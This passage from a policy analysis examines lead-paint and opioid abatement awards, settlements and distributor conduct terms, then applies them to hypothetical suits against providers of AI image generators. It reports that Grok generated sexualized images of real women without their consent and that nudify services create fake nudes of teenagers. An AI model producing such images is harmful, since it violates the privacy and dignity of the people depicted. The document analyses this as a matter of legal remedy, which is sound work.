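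Los Angeles County received $134 million and planned to treat 4,000 to 5,000 homes over eight years, according to the Office of Supervisor Janice Hahn's *LA County to Use $134 Million Lead Paint Settlement to Remove Lead*. That is about $27,000 to $33,500 per home, including the cost of running the program. The county has more than 900,000 homes built before 1950, so even meeting the target would reach only about one in 200 of them. If the other governments faced similar costs, the whole $305 million would treat around 10,000 of 1.5 million homes.

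The county finished its 500th home in October 2023, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *The Lead Free Homes LA Program Achieves 500 Homes Successfully Remediated* (2023). The program began in 2019, so it was moving at about a quarter of the planned pace or slightly less. The paint companies may not have paid for all 500 homes. The federal government gave the program $5.7 million in 2021, according to HeySoCal's *County receives $5.7M in federal funds for the Lead Free Homes LA* (2021). That would pay for about 200 homes at the county's planned cost.

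Progress elsewhere also looks slow. San Diego did not open applications until April 2024, almost five years after the settlement, according to the Environmental Health Coalition's *Homeowners Can Now Apply for City of San Diego’s Low or No-Cost* (2024). San Francisco received about $21 million, according to the City Attorney's *San Francisco will get about $21 million to protect children and families*. The city has more than 235,000 homes built before 1950 and has had to choose among them. It limits most of the help to pre-1950 buildings in three zip codes, with nine or fewer units and a child under six living there or visiting, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Fix Lead SF for property owners*. A family elsewhere in the city can qualify if a child has a high blood lead level and the health department has ordered repairs.

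The slow start partly reflects the ordinary work of finding homes, persuading owners, testing paint and hiring certified contractors. It also suggests that the trial judge's four-year limit was too short. A program working at Los Angeles's pace could have had to return most of its money to the paint makers. The settlement also gave the county some freedom over how to use its share. After the Eaton Fire of January 2025 spread lead onto houses downwind, the county used settlement money to test them, according to LAist.

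### How judges priced the opioid plans

Judges in opioid cases had a harder calculation because they were pricing services for people instead of repairs to buildings. Three of them made that calculation after contested trials.

| Where | Defendants | Years covered | Amount ordered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2019 | Johnson & Johnson | 1 | $465 million | Reversed, 2021 |
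| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio, 2022 | CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | 15 | $650 million | Vacated, 2025 |
| Baltimore, 2025 | McKesson, AmerisourceBergen | 10 | $100.5 million | Vacated, 2026 |

All three awards fell because higher courts rejected liability, so no appeals court has said which judge did the arithmetic properly.

Oklahoma had asked for decades of funding. The judge thought that the state had proved the cost of its plan for only one year, so he ordered one year of funding. He first set the amount at $572 million, then had to correct it because he had priced one hospital training program at $107.6 million when it cost $107,600.

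Baltimore's case is the most useful guide to the method, because Judge Lawrence Fletcher-Hill explained nearly every cut. Susan Sherman, a public health professor at Johns Hopkins University, drew up the city's plan, which covered overdose drugs, treatment, education, help for particular groups and monitoring. An economist, William Padula, priced it at $9.05 billion over 15 years. He reduced that to $7.2 billion, mainly because only about 81% of the city's opioid addiction had begun with prescription drugs. He then took 97% of the result, the share of the harm that the jury had blamed on the two companies. Finally, he converted the total to present value, the sum that would cover the future bills if the city invested it now, which produced the request for $5.26 billion.

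Fletcher-Hill thought the evidence could not support 97%. He calculated the largest share that it could support:

- He removed 26.4% because doctors had prescribed that portion of the misused pills in good faith.
- He took a tenth off the remainder for sales that had nothing to do with the distributors' misconduct.
- He took off another tenth, from 2014 onwards, for the sellers of heroin and illegal fentanyl.
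- He kept only a third of what was left, because pharmacies and illegal pill sellers had also played a part.

Multiplying 0.736 by 0.9, 0.9 and one-third gives just under 20%. The exact figure was 19.92%, because the heroin and fentanyl reduction did not apply to the earliest years. This percentage had little to do with market share. The two companies had about 60% of the city's prescription opioid market, according to city lawyers quoted by the Miami Herald.

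He also shortened the plan from 15 years to 10. The city had offered no evidence of misconduct by the companies after 2019 or 2020, so he reasoned that the effects of their earlier misconduct were fading.

These two changes explain only part of the reduction. Changing the share from 97% to 19.92% would have left a bill of about $1.1 billion, and also dropping the last five years would have brought it to somewhere above $700 million. He cut the rest, down to $100.5 million, by removing services. The largest was addiction treatment, most of which is already covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes.

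The city had argued that other funding was irrelevant. In an ordinary injury case, the victim's insurance does not reduce the damages a defendant owes, a principle lawyers call the collateral source rule. Fletcher-Hill held that the rule did not apply to abatement, and the federal judge in the Ohio case had agreed. Judges in Florida and New Mexico disagreed. Fletcher-Hill said that he might still charge a company the full cost of clearing a landslide from a road, even if a government would normally do the work, but he considered the opioid epidemic far more complicated.

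Fletcher-Hill's approach reserves money for services that nobody else will fund. It also means that taxpayers keep paying for treatment that a company helped to make necessary, and that a state with generous public insurance wins a smaller fund than a state with poor coverage. Neither seems a good result, but the city made his decision easier because its experts had not assessed which services already existed or compared the cost of each item with its benefit. They said the plan would raise the share of addicted residents in treatment from 13% to 41.7%, but the researcher who built the model admitted adjusting it until it gave that answer. Fletcher-Hill wrote that "the posited result is producing the model".

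He mostly approved work that brings people to services, such as drop-in centers, outreach vans, helplines and overdose response teams. He left out HIV prevention and job training as too far removed from what the companies had done. He also refused to fund improvements in police work, which he thought belonged in the police budget.

### The formula, applied to AI-generated abuse imagery

Most of these calculations have the same structure:

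Fund = people who need a service × share who use it × yearly cost per person × years × defendant's share of responsibility

Some costs, such as a helpline, do not depend much on the number of users, and go in as a fixed yearly sum.

Suppose a state sues the provider of a hosted image generator and asks for a fund to help teenagers. All the figures here are assumptions for illustration. AI-generated abuse imagery affects 10,000 teenagers in the state each year, and 20% of them use the fund's services, at $3,000 per teenager, mostly for counseling. The state also spends $4 million a year on removing images and helping schools respond. The program lasts five years, and the court holds the company responsible for 40% of the harm.

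Counseling 2,000 teenagers at $3,000 each costs $6 million a year. Adding the $4 million makes $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. The company's 40% share is $20 million, before conversion to present value.

The figure of 10,000 a year is at least possible for a large state. If a state has a million people aged 13 to 17, Thorn's finding that 4% have had a deepfake nude made of them implies 40,000 victims. Thorn did not ask how many had become victims in the past year, but if the 40,000 built up evenly over four years, there would be 10,000 new victims a year.

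The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Assumed | Range tried | Resulting fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 5 | 1 to 15 | $4 million to $60 million |
| Company's share | 40% | 20% to 100% | $10 million to $50 million |
| Teenagers who use the services | 20% | 10% to 50% | $14 million to $38 million |
| Cost per teenager | $3,000 | $1,500 to $6,000 | $14 million to $32 million |
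| Fixed yearly cost | $4 million | $2 million to $8 million | $16 million to $28 million |
| Teenagers affected each year | 10,000 | 6,000 to 14,000 | $15 million to $25 million |

The number of years and the company's share affect the fund's size most. Doubling either doubles the fund, but doubling the number of teenagers raises it by only 60% because the fixed costs stay the same. Judges have also differed most on these two, with the years ranging from one in Oklahoma to 15 in Ohio, and the share from 20% in Baltimore to full liability for each paint maker in California.

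The number of victims looks less important in the table only because its range reflects just the sampling error in Thorn's survey. The choice of survey matters much more. A state that relied on Steel's 36% would put 90,000 teenagers into the formula and ask for $116 million, but a company's lawyers would point out how few families had agreed to take part in Steel's survey.

A state would find the 40% hard to prove. The company's records would not show how many images rival services had made. The state might reach 40% by showing that half of the images came from the company's service and that a fifth of the people who made them would otherwise have used a rival, since 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4. A judge who followed Fletcher-Hill might then remove another third for the classmates who passed the pictures on, which would cut the fund to about $13 million. Grok's share might be small, since its best-documented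 pictures were of women on X and teenagers seem to rely more on nudify services.

### What the money could buy

Counseling is the largest item in the example and the most open to challenge. A company would argue that treating a girl for distress caused by last year's picture is compensation for past harm, which the California court excluded from its fund. The state would reply that she needs help in the future, as an addicted person needs treatment, and the judges in the opioid cases accepted that treatment can count as abatement. Even if the state won that point, Fletcher-Hill's ruling suggests that a judge might leave out costs that Medicaid or a family's insurance already covers. Without counseling, the fund in the example falls from $20 million to $8 million.

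Removal help is easier to defend. Staff could find copies of a picture, send removal requests to platforms and repeat the requests when it reappears, which few families can do well by themselves. This work is the nearest equivalent to dredging the stream because it deals directly with the continuing effects of the company's conduct. Insurance also does not pay for it.

With school protocols, teachers would know whom to call, how to preserve evidence without copying the image, and how to keep the victim in class. Forensic equipment and staff would help police trace who made a picture and identify children in it. But a judge might say that schools and police should pay for these out of their ordinary budgets. A state would do better to show what each district already has and then ask for something new, such as a specialist team that serves every district. Fletcher-Hill let Baltimore spend its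 fund only on work beyond the ordinary budget, and he required detailed reports, every four months at first.

A lead program can at least finish with a house. Once contractors replace the windows and doors, the new ones won't have lead paint, because it is now illegal in homes. The walls may need more work if the paint peels, but the number of dangerous homes should keep falling. Los Angeles County can count the 500 homes in its program and expect nearly all of them to stay safe.

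Someone with a saved copy can repost a picture that was removed from a website, and new victims appear each year while people can use the tools. After five years, the state in the example would have helped 10,000 teenagers and could face the same $10 million bill in the sixth. Besides the fund, the state would need an order stopping the company's tool from making the pictures. Fletcher-Hill cut five years from Baltimore's plan because the distributors' misconduct had ended, so such an order might also shorten the fund.

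## How the opioid settlements were reached and the money was spent

Courts disagreed about whether selling opioids could be a public nuisance, and higher courts overturned the opioid abatement awards in Oklahoma, Ohio and Baltimore. Opioid companies have nevertheless agreed to settlements worth nearly $60 billion.

### Three thousand lawsuits and one judge

Local and state governments began suing opioid companies in the early 2000s, according to *Initial stakeholder perceptions around opioid settlement funds in Pennsylvania*. In 2017 a panel of federal judges sent the pending federal suits to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland for multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles their shared pretrial work, such as gathering evidence from the defendants. Each suit remains separate and can return to its home court for trial. By July 2021 more than 3,000 plaintiffs had sued, according to Fierce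 Pharma.

Many state attorneys general sued in their own states' courts. They negotiated alongside the lawyers for cities and counties, with help from Polster and professional mediators, according to National Opioid Settlement (2024), the official website for the agreements.

The courts could not try all 3,000 cases, so a few went first and gave both sides some idea of what the rest were worth. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors announced their settlement in July 2021. That November, Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Johnson & Johnson. Later that month, a jury in Polster's court found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable to Lake and Trumbull counties. It was the first trial that pharmacy companies had completed over the opioid crisis, according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal*. In July 2022 the judge in the Huntington case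 ruled for the distributors, and soon afterwards Polster ordered the pharmacy chains to pay the two Ohio counties $650 million.

By the end of 2022, the three chains had agreed to national settlements worth up to $13.2 billion. Polster's award came to roughly $1,500 for each of the 435,000 or so residents of Lake and Trumbull counties. The same rate nationwide would come to about $500 billion. Many counties had weaker evidence or less helpful state law, and the chains could appeal. But even a 3% chance of paying that much would have an expected cost of $15 billion, more than the settlements were worth.

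Governments also had good reason to settle, because they could lose in court. The Oklahoma reversal came while cities and counties elsewhere were deciding whether to join the first national deal by its 2 January 2022 deadline. Ohio governments had obtained nearly $1 billion in opioid settlements, according to their lawyer Peter Weinberger, before the state's Supreme Court held in December 2024 that Ohio law did not allow such claims. Lake and Trumbull counties, which had won at trial, then lost their award.

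Washington State rejected the distributors' national deal and went to trial. It settled for up to $518 million after six months, once the evidence had closed, according to the City of Lake Forest Park's *Resolution No. 1855*.

### A price that rose with participation

A company that settled with a state could still face suits from that state's counties, including ones that had not yet sued. The distributors therefore made nearly half of their payments depend on how many local governments gave up their claims.

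The terms appear in National Opioid Settlement's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022). States and localities could receive about $18.6 billion for abatement, and 55% of this was a base payment. The other 45% came as bonuses:

- A state earned 40% if it resolved essentially all local claims. It could persuade local governments to sign, or its legislature could pass a law ending their existing suits and barring new ones.
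- A state that fell short could earn up to 25% for settling with localities that had already sued, and up to 15% for also bringing in larger localities that had not.
- The last 5% became available from the sixth year, if no new local suit had got past its early stages.

If a state's full share is $500 million, its base payment is $275 million. It gets $200 million more for complete peace and another $25 million if no new suits are filed. If localities with 10% of the relevant population stay out, the state earns $95 million on the two sliding scales ($50 million and $45 million) instead of the $200 million. Their refusal costs the state and its other localities $105 million, even if none of the holdouts ever wins a case. A locality that refused to join also received nothing from the fund.

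National Opioid Settlement's *Distributors* (2021), a one-page chart of the bonuses, describes the 40% as payment "in exchange for near full peace". By February 2022, 46 of 49 eligible states had joined. More than 90% of the eligible localities that had sued had joined or lost their claims through state legislation, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Three Major Drug Distributors Reach $19.5-Bn Opioid Settlement*.

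The distributors also got to spread their payments over 18 annual installments. If the installments were equal, the $21 billion total would be worth only about $14 billion at the start, at 5% interest, though the actual schedule pays more in the early years. Each company owes only its own share, which is 38.1% for McKesson, 31.0% for AmerisourceBergen and 30.9% for Cardinal Health. The California paint makers, by contrast, had each faced liability for the whole fund. A distributor can also defer part of a payment that exceeds 20% of its yearly operating cash flow.

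Courts entered the agreements as consent judgments, which also require the companies to change how they handle opioids.

### The main agreements

The table shows the most that each company will pay and the minimum share that governments must spend on opioid remediation, which means treating and preventing addiction and dealing with its other effects. The amounts and periods are from National Opioid Settlement, and the shares are from the Michigan Association of Counties' *National Opioid Settlements Reporting and Spending Requirements* (2025).

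| Company | Maximum payment | Period | Minimum for remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen | $21 billion | 18 years | 85% |
| Walgreens | $5.52 billion | 15 years | 95% |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | up to 9 years | 86.5% |
| CVS | $4.90 billion | 10 years | 95.5% |
| Teva | $3.34 billion, plus overdose medicine or cash | 13 years | 85% |
| Walmart | $2.74 billion | up to 6 years | 85% |
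| Allergan | $2.02 billion | 7 years | 85% |

These add up to about $44.5 billion, including some lawyers' fees and earlier settlements with individual states. Smaller deals and settlements with other companies brought the total to $58.58 billion by April 2026, according to the *Global Settlement Tracker* (2026), a running count by the lawyer Christine Minhee. That includes a $774 million deal with the supermarket company Albertsons that was not yet final.

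Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, settled through bankruptcy. Its March 2022 deal with 48 states was worth up to $6 billion, according to NACo's *Brief History of the $26 Billion Settlement*. The deal would have protected the company's owners, the Sackler family, from opioid suits, even those brought by people who had not agreed to it. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law did not allow this. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a replacement worth up to $7.4 billion. The Sacklers are to pay most of it over 15 years, and people who reject the deal can still sue them.

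### Who gets the money, and what they must report

Unless a state and its localities agree otherwise, the *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (Law Insider) allocates 15% of the distributors' money to the state government, 15% to cities and counties, and 70% to a state account for future abatement work. Many states negotiated their own division. Michigan, which expects nearly $1.8 billion by 2040, gives half directly to local governments, according to CBS News. Local officials control nearly half of the opioid money nationwide, according to *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026).

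The distributors' settlement requires governments to spend at least 85% of the money on opioid remediation over its full 18 years, but not in any single year. Remediation can also include almost any program meant to address opioid misuse. Governments have to report only spending that officials class as something other than remediation, so a county that classed a pickleball court as drug prevention would not have to report it under that clause.

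The negotiators set the minimum shares with the tobacco settlement in mind. In 1998 cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, but less than 3% went to programs that help people stop smoking (Shi and Wen 2026, *The Effect of Opioid Abatement Funds on the Utilization of Medications*). Wisconsin sold the rights to decades of its tobacco payments for about $1.3 billion in 2002 and spent it all within one budget cycle.

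States have added their own reporting rules, which vary widely. *Methodology* (Minhee, 2026) sorts them into ten categories. The states with the best reporting have public dashboards, some publish only press releases or budget statutes, and in some places only journalists have published any figures. In 2024, Michigan was not tracking local spending at all.

### What governments bought

Sixty billion dollars over 18 years is about $3.3 billion a year, or $550 a year for each of the estimated 6.1 million Americans with opioid use disorder.

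The fullest record of spending is a database that KFF Health News, a health policy newsroom, compiles with Johns Hopkins University researchers and Shatterproof, an addiction non-profit. The team found that governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024, including about $615 million for treatment and $279 million for medicines that reverse overdoses. It could not trace about a fifth of the money through public records. For 2025, it found some 17,500 entries totaling about $3.7 billion spent or committed. Housing received more than $340 million of that, or about 9%, according to *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026). Connecticut, for instance, is putting $58.6 million into rental vouchers and case managers for people with addictions.

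Pattani also found $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, $130,000 for Flock surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in Gilmer County, West Virginia. Elsewhere in New Jersey, officials spent settlement money on concerts, bounce houses and police dogs (DiFilippo, 2026, *Opioid settlement spending shows need for more oversight, NJ advocates warn*). Louisiana gives its sheriffs 20% of its settlement money, and millions went to police equipment and technology (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026, *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash*).

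Most of these sums are small, and the three purchases in Camden, Carmel and Gilmer County add up to less than 0.01% of the 2025 total. All spending related to law enforcement came to about $61 million in 2024, a little over 2% of that year's total, and some of it paid for social workers who go with officers to overdose calls.

A bigger risk is that governments use settlement money to replace funding they already provided, a practice called supplantation, so that total spending on addiction hardly rises. Only 13 states and Washington, D.C. ban it, according to Shi and Wen. Despite its ban, Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget set off a dispute over using opioid money for existing responsibilities (Spears and Pattani, 2026, *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*). New Jersey also has a ban, yet New Brunswick reported spending $520,000 on "budgetary offsets and allocations"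 in its community services department. In Arizona, the legislature moved $115 million of opioid money to the prison system, and the attorney general sued to stop it and lost.

Other governments have been slow to spend their money. Local governments in Wisconsin had received more than $160 million by the end of 2025, but only eight of 87 had spent more than half of their share, and 16 had spent nothing. The state government had spent about $35 million of its $90 million by September. In New Mexico, about half of the counties and most municipalities had spent none of their share of the $110 million that local governments had received, although the state had the country's largest rise in overdose deaths (Boyd, 2026, *NM cities slow to spend $110M in opioid settlement funds*). The state auditor blamed a shortage of treatment providers and poor coordination, among other things.

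Saving some of the money makes sense when payments shrink over time and a clinic needs staff for many years. Money cannot quickly produce the nurses and counselors New Mexico needs. The lead paint program had a similar problem with certified contractors.

### Whether the money saved lives

Two studies have looked for effects of the settlement money, and neither is conclusive. *The Relationship Between Receipt of Opioid Settlement Funds and Reductions in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) compared states that received more money per person with states that received less. Each additional dollar per person was associated with a 0.99% larger fall in opioid deaths in 2022 and a 2.46% larger fall in 2023.

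This is a correlation, and it looks too large for the money to explain fully. Governments received about $6 billion in 2022 and 2023, or $18 per person. If each dollar per person cut deaths by 2.46%, the payments would have prevented more than a third of opioid deaths in 2023, before many governments had spent much of their share. McBain and colleagues also found that states with higher death rates had received more per person. Deaths in those states might have fallen faster anyway, perhaps because their epidemics had started earlier.

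Shi and Wen used data from 42 states from 2016 to 2023 to compare states that had put settlement money into treatment with those that had not, weighting the comparison states to match earlier trends. Admissions to treatment rose by 13.2%, which was on the edge of statistical significance. They detected no effect on the use of methadone, buprenorphine and similar medicines, which are the best-supported treatment for opioid addiction. In states that ban supplantation, admissions involving these medicines more than tripled, but Shi and Wen warn that this estimate depends on few comparison states.

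The study's measure of spending was also crude. A state counted as funding treatment whether it committed $228,000, as Connecticut did, or $18.2 million, as Colorado did. The modest rise in admissions is believable, but it is weak evidence of what the settlements as a whole have achieved.

Wisconsin's attorney general and health secretary credited settlement money after the state's opioid deaths fell by 42.5% in 2024. Jiyue Wang, in a commentary for Wisconsin Watch (2026), pointed out that most of the money was still in the bank and that deaths were falling almost everywhere. Wang's objection is convincing, because one state's unspent money cannot be the main cause of a nationwide decline.

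### Could AI image companies settle in the same way?

The opioid companies settled because they were few and could pay, governments could show large public costs, and the companies faced the risk of enormous verdicts at trial and wanted the litigation to end. These conditions hold only in part for AI-generated abuse imagery.

The companies that run large hosted models are easy to find and have valuable businesses to protect. There are few of them, so they could negotiate with the attorneys general much as the three opioid distributors did. But the distributors were in the same trade and faced nearly the same accusations, whereas the best evidence about hosted image generators concerns Grok. Other providers would have little reason to contribute to a settlement unless a state could show that their models had also made abuse imagery. A national deal might therefore involve only one company.

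Few nudify services could take part in such a deal. Their operators may be anonymous or abroad, and the operator of a small website could not promise eighteen years of payments. An operator can also close one site and open another under a new name, which is cheaper than settling.

The public costs are also harder to measure and probably much smaller. Opioid plaintiffs could count deaths, hospital visits and treatment places, and lawyers in the Ohio case put the damage in two counties at $3.3 billion. No state has comparable figures for fake nudes. The illustrative program in the previous section cost $10 million a year for a million teenagers. At that rate, covering all 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 would cost $210 million a year, and five years would cost slightly less than the distributors pay in an average year. This estimate leaves out adults, who were most of the people in the Grok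 pictures, but a fund several times larger would still be small beside the opioid settlements. Lower costs make a settlement more affordable but also give a company less reason to fear a trial.

The threat may come from civil penalties instead. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. If Virginia could connect 1% of them to its residents, and a judge treated each as a willful violation, its $2,500 penalty would total $45 million. A judge might well count violations differently, perhaps treating the decision to release the tool as one violation. Lawyers cannot agree on a realistic settlement amount until a court decides how to count violations, and the image cases have not yet produced anything like the $650 million award in Ohio.

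The wish for a final end to litigation is the hardest condition to meet. Johnson & Johnson had stopped selling opioids in 2020, so its settlement resolved claims about a business it had already left. An AI company keeps releasing new models. A state would be unwise to give up claims over models that nobody has seen, and a company that settled only past claims would face new ones if its next model could also make fake nude images of real people.

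Opioid companies also paid for protection from lawsuits by thousands of local governments. Far fewer governments have sued over AI images, and a company may see no point in paying a city that has not sued. If hundreds of school districts and cities sued, as they did over opioids, a bonus for getting all of them to join a settlement would become useful. Until then, a group of attorneys general could more easily negotiate with one provider at a time.

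### What the victims would receive

The national opioid agreements pay governments, and people who became addicted or lost relatives receive nothing directly. According to National Opioid Settlement, the agreements do not waive private individuals' claims, so those people can still sue the companies. Purdue's bankruptcy plan, by contrast, includes a separate fund of roughly $850 million for individual victims.

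A state that wanted to pay people depicted in AI-generated abuse images would have to do the same, and the choice would be hard with a small settlement. If the state in the earlier example divided its $20 million among the 50,000 teenagers affected over five years, each would receive $400 and nothing would remain for removing the pictures. The parties would also have to decide how victims could prove their claims without sending the images to another stranger.

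A government settlement leaves individual claims intact, which also makes it less valuable to an AI company than it was to a drug distributor. A person suing a distributor over addiction has to account for the role of the doctor who prescribed the pills and often for their own misuse of them. A woman whom Grok undressed in an image without her consent did nothing to cause it, and the company may have a record of who requested it. She and everyone else in such images could still sue the company after it paid the state.

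## Court orders that change how a company operates

The three largest opioid distributors agreed in their settlement to pay money and to change how they sell controlled drugs. The conduct terms fill 54 pages of an exhibit, *Injunctive Relief* (2022), and are a detailed model for an order governing how an AI company runs an image generator. They also left some patients without medicines they needed, and a court that copied them carelessly could cause similar harm.

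### What a judge needs before enforcing an order

If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt and, for example, fine it every day until it complies. But the order must make clear what the company has to do. Federal judges must describe the required or forbidden acts "in reasonable detail", and many state courts have similar rules. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2019 that judges should not use civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the conduct was wrongful.

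An order to "make Grok safe" would fail that test. An order to refuse requests to undress a real person in a photograph is much clearer, but a judge would also need to set an acceptable failure rate, because no filter catches everything. If the order allowed no mistakes, the company would probably breach it on the first day, while an order requiring only reasonable efforts could leave the two sides arguing for years about what is reasonable.

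In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a federal lawsuit over opioid prescriptions (Richer 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). A Justice Department official said the company must add safeguards so that pharmacies dispense controlled drugs "only when medically appropriate". Two years earlier CVS had objected that the government was holding its pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". A fixed limit on how many pills a pharmacy can buy is easier to check, because a pharmacist and a prosecutor can disagree about what is appropriate for almost any patient.

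The defendant also has to be able to comply, because inability to comply is a defense to civil contempt. The provider of a hosted model can obey an order about what the model produces, but a paint maker could not have obeyed an order to strip lead paint from other people's walls.

Finally, someone outside the company has to check that it complies. In 2008 McKesson settled federal allegations that it had failed to report suspicious opioid orders and set up a monitoring program, according to a complaint by the Ohio Attorney General (2018). In 2017 it paid $150 million to settle further federal allegations, including that it had not properly followed its own program.

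### The distributors' terms

The terms took effect on 1 July 2022, according to the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the distributors' trade association. Most of them last ten years.

Each distributor must limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can buy in a given period. Statistical models set most of these limits, using the pharmacy's size, its past orders and what nearby pharmacies buy. Sales staff have no say in them and cannot earn bonuses tied solely to controlled drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2026) has confirmed that federal law sets no such limits, although it requires distributors to detect and report suspicious orders.

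Suppose a pharmacy has a limit of 10,000 oxycodone pills a month, has already bought 9,500 and orders another 1,000. The distributor must block the whole order and report it to any state that wants such reports. The distributor has up to 250 characters to explain what was suspicious, and "order is of unusual size" is not enough by itself. If a computer error lets the order through, the distributor does not breach the terms as long as it reports the error within five business days.

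The distributor cannot tell a pharmacy its limit or warn that the pharmacy is close to reaching it. Krista Tongring, a former DEA lawyer, said the secrecy stops pharmacies from arranging their orders to get around the limits (Swetlitz, 2023, *Secret limits to stop ‘suspicious’ Xanax and Adderall orders*). A pharmacy that wants a higher limit must explain why and provide three months of data, and the distributor may visit before deciding.

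A pharmacy can also buy from several distributors, each of which sees only its own sales, so the terms created a clearinghouse, a shared database run by an outside vendor, to collect sales data from all three companies. Each distributor can see a pharmacy's total purchases but not how much each rival sold it. The companies pay $7.5 million a year for the first two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, or $39 million in all.

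An outside monitor checks each company's compliance for five years, normally for no more than $3 million a year. Every year it examines a sample of files, such as those of pharmacies that asked for higher limits, and reviews how the company sets limits and pays its sales staff. It reports to the company and to a committee of state attorneys general. The monitor serves for only half of the ten years, and the terms leave the states and companies to negotiate what happens afterwards.

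A state that suspects a breach cannot usually go straight to court. It sends a notice, the company has 30 days to reply, and the two sides meet at least 15 days later. The monitor then has 30 days to decide whether the problem continues. If it does, the company has 30 days to write a plan, which the monitor reviews before the company must act on it. If everyone takes all the time allowed, this lasts about five months. A state can skip these steps only if there is an immediate threat to health, safety or welfare, or a public emergency.

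### Patients who went without

In June 2022, AmerisourceBergen (2022) told pharmacies that it would flag more orders and automatically cancel and report the flagged ones. By the following March, distributors had canceled tens of thousands of orders, according to Partnership to End Addiction's summary of a New York Times investigation. The limits apply to all controlled drugs, so they also affected people taking Adderall for attention disorders or Xanax for anxiety. The number of cancellations does not show how many of the orders were legitimate.

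Pharmacists described large cuts in their supply. Richard Glotzer, who runs a pharmacy in Millwood, New York, told Swetlitz that Cardinal Health sent him 100 pills for attention disorders in February 2023, compared with about 3,700 the month before. Benjamin Jolley in Salt Lake City said Cardinal stopped sending him any controlled drugs after he reached his limit for fentanyl lozenges. He turned away hundreds of patients, including some with cancer pain.

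The most troubling cases involve the addiction medicine buprenorphine, which is itself a controlled opioid. *Injunctive Relief* lists its single-ingredient form as high-risk, so large orders of it count as a warning sign. *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* (Varisco, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups and four interviews with 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. Some rationed the drug and gave priority to regular customers. One said that a store next to a treatment center had reached its limit with two weeks left in the period. Such interviews can help explain how the limits cause harm, but not how often.

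A survey suggests that the direct effect is fairly small. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* (Hendy, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reports on 601 patients of one practice in five states, surveyed in August and September 2024. In the previous year, 192 (32%) had gone without buprenorphine because they could not fill a prescription. But of the 165 who described a problem filling one, only 15 said the pharmacy could not order the drug because of a limit or a backorder. The most common problem, which 90 reported, was that the pharmacy had to order more. Some of those pharmacies may have kept little in stock because they feared attracting attention, which patients would not know.

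Shortages also predate the settlement. In a survey reported by Pharmacy Times several years earlier, about 75% of pharmacists had at least three problems with stopped shipments of controlled drugs in 18 months. The share of pharmacies carrying buprenorphine rose from 33% in 2017 to 39% in 2023, according to USC Mann's *Despite Relaxed Prescribing Rules, Opioid Addiction Treatment Still Hard to Find*. The limits probably reduced access at particular pharmacies without causing a general collapse. Their benefits are just as hard to measure. Illegal fentanyl caused most opioid deaths by 2022, so even perfect control of pharmacy orders could have prevented only a minority.

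The distributors reply that they are doing what the states asked. Their trade association's president told Chain Drug Review that companies had used limits for more than a decade and that the DEA had given them little guidance on what counts as suspicious. AmerisourceBergen told Swetlitz that distributors had to walk "a legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying medicines and preventing misuse. Cardinal acknowledged "some supply challenges" and said it worked with each customer to resolve them. According to the Healthcare Distribution Alliance's *Expanding Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder (MOUD)*, most distributors can raise a limit if the pharmacy documents its need, though approval may take time.

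The reply is partly convincing because the agreement did require limits and secrecy, but it let the companies choose the level of each limit. State pharmacy regulators on a task force convened by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) concluded that many distributors were less flexible than the agreement allowed (*Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications*, 2025). The task force said people had come to see distributors as a "pseudo-regulatory agency" and recommended asking the attorneys general to reconsider the terms. It also described how the warning signs affect patients. For example, some pharmacies may refuse cash for buprenorphine because a high share of cash payments looks suspicious.

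The monitor's reviews help to explain the companies' caution. The monitor checks whether distributors had good reasons for raising limits and for shipping orders above them, but none of the listed reviews counts the legitimate orders that a distributor refused. A distributor therefore risks much more by shipping too much than by shipping too little.

### The same terms for an image generator

A court could adapt each of these terms to the provider of a hosted image model. The table gives a possible version of each.

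| Distributors' term | Version for a hosted image model | What to measure | Lawful uses at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Refuse sexual edits of real people | Share of abusive requests that succeed; share of lawful ones refused | Swimwear advertising, medical pictures, performers editing their own photos |
| Blocking and reporting | Suspend accounts that keep trying; report suspected CSAM | Time before suspension; share of reports that hold up on review | Artists and safety researchers who often trigger the filter |
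| Clearinghouse | Share fingerprints of known abuse images | Time to add a fingerprint; share of altered copies recognized | Lawful pictures listed by mistake or out of spite |
| Outside monitor | Auditor with a secret test set | Both kinds of error, for each product and release | Anything near the line, if the auditor counts only missed abuse |
| Ten-year term | Cover the provider's later models too | Test results before each release | New lawful features that the provider delays |

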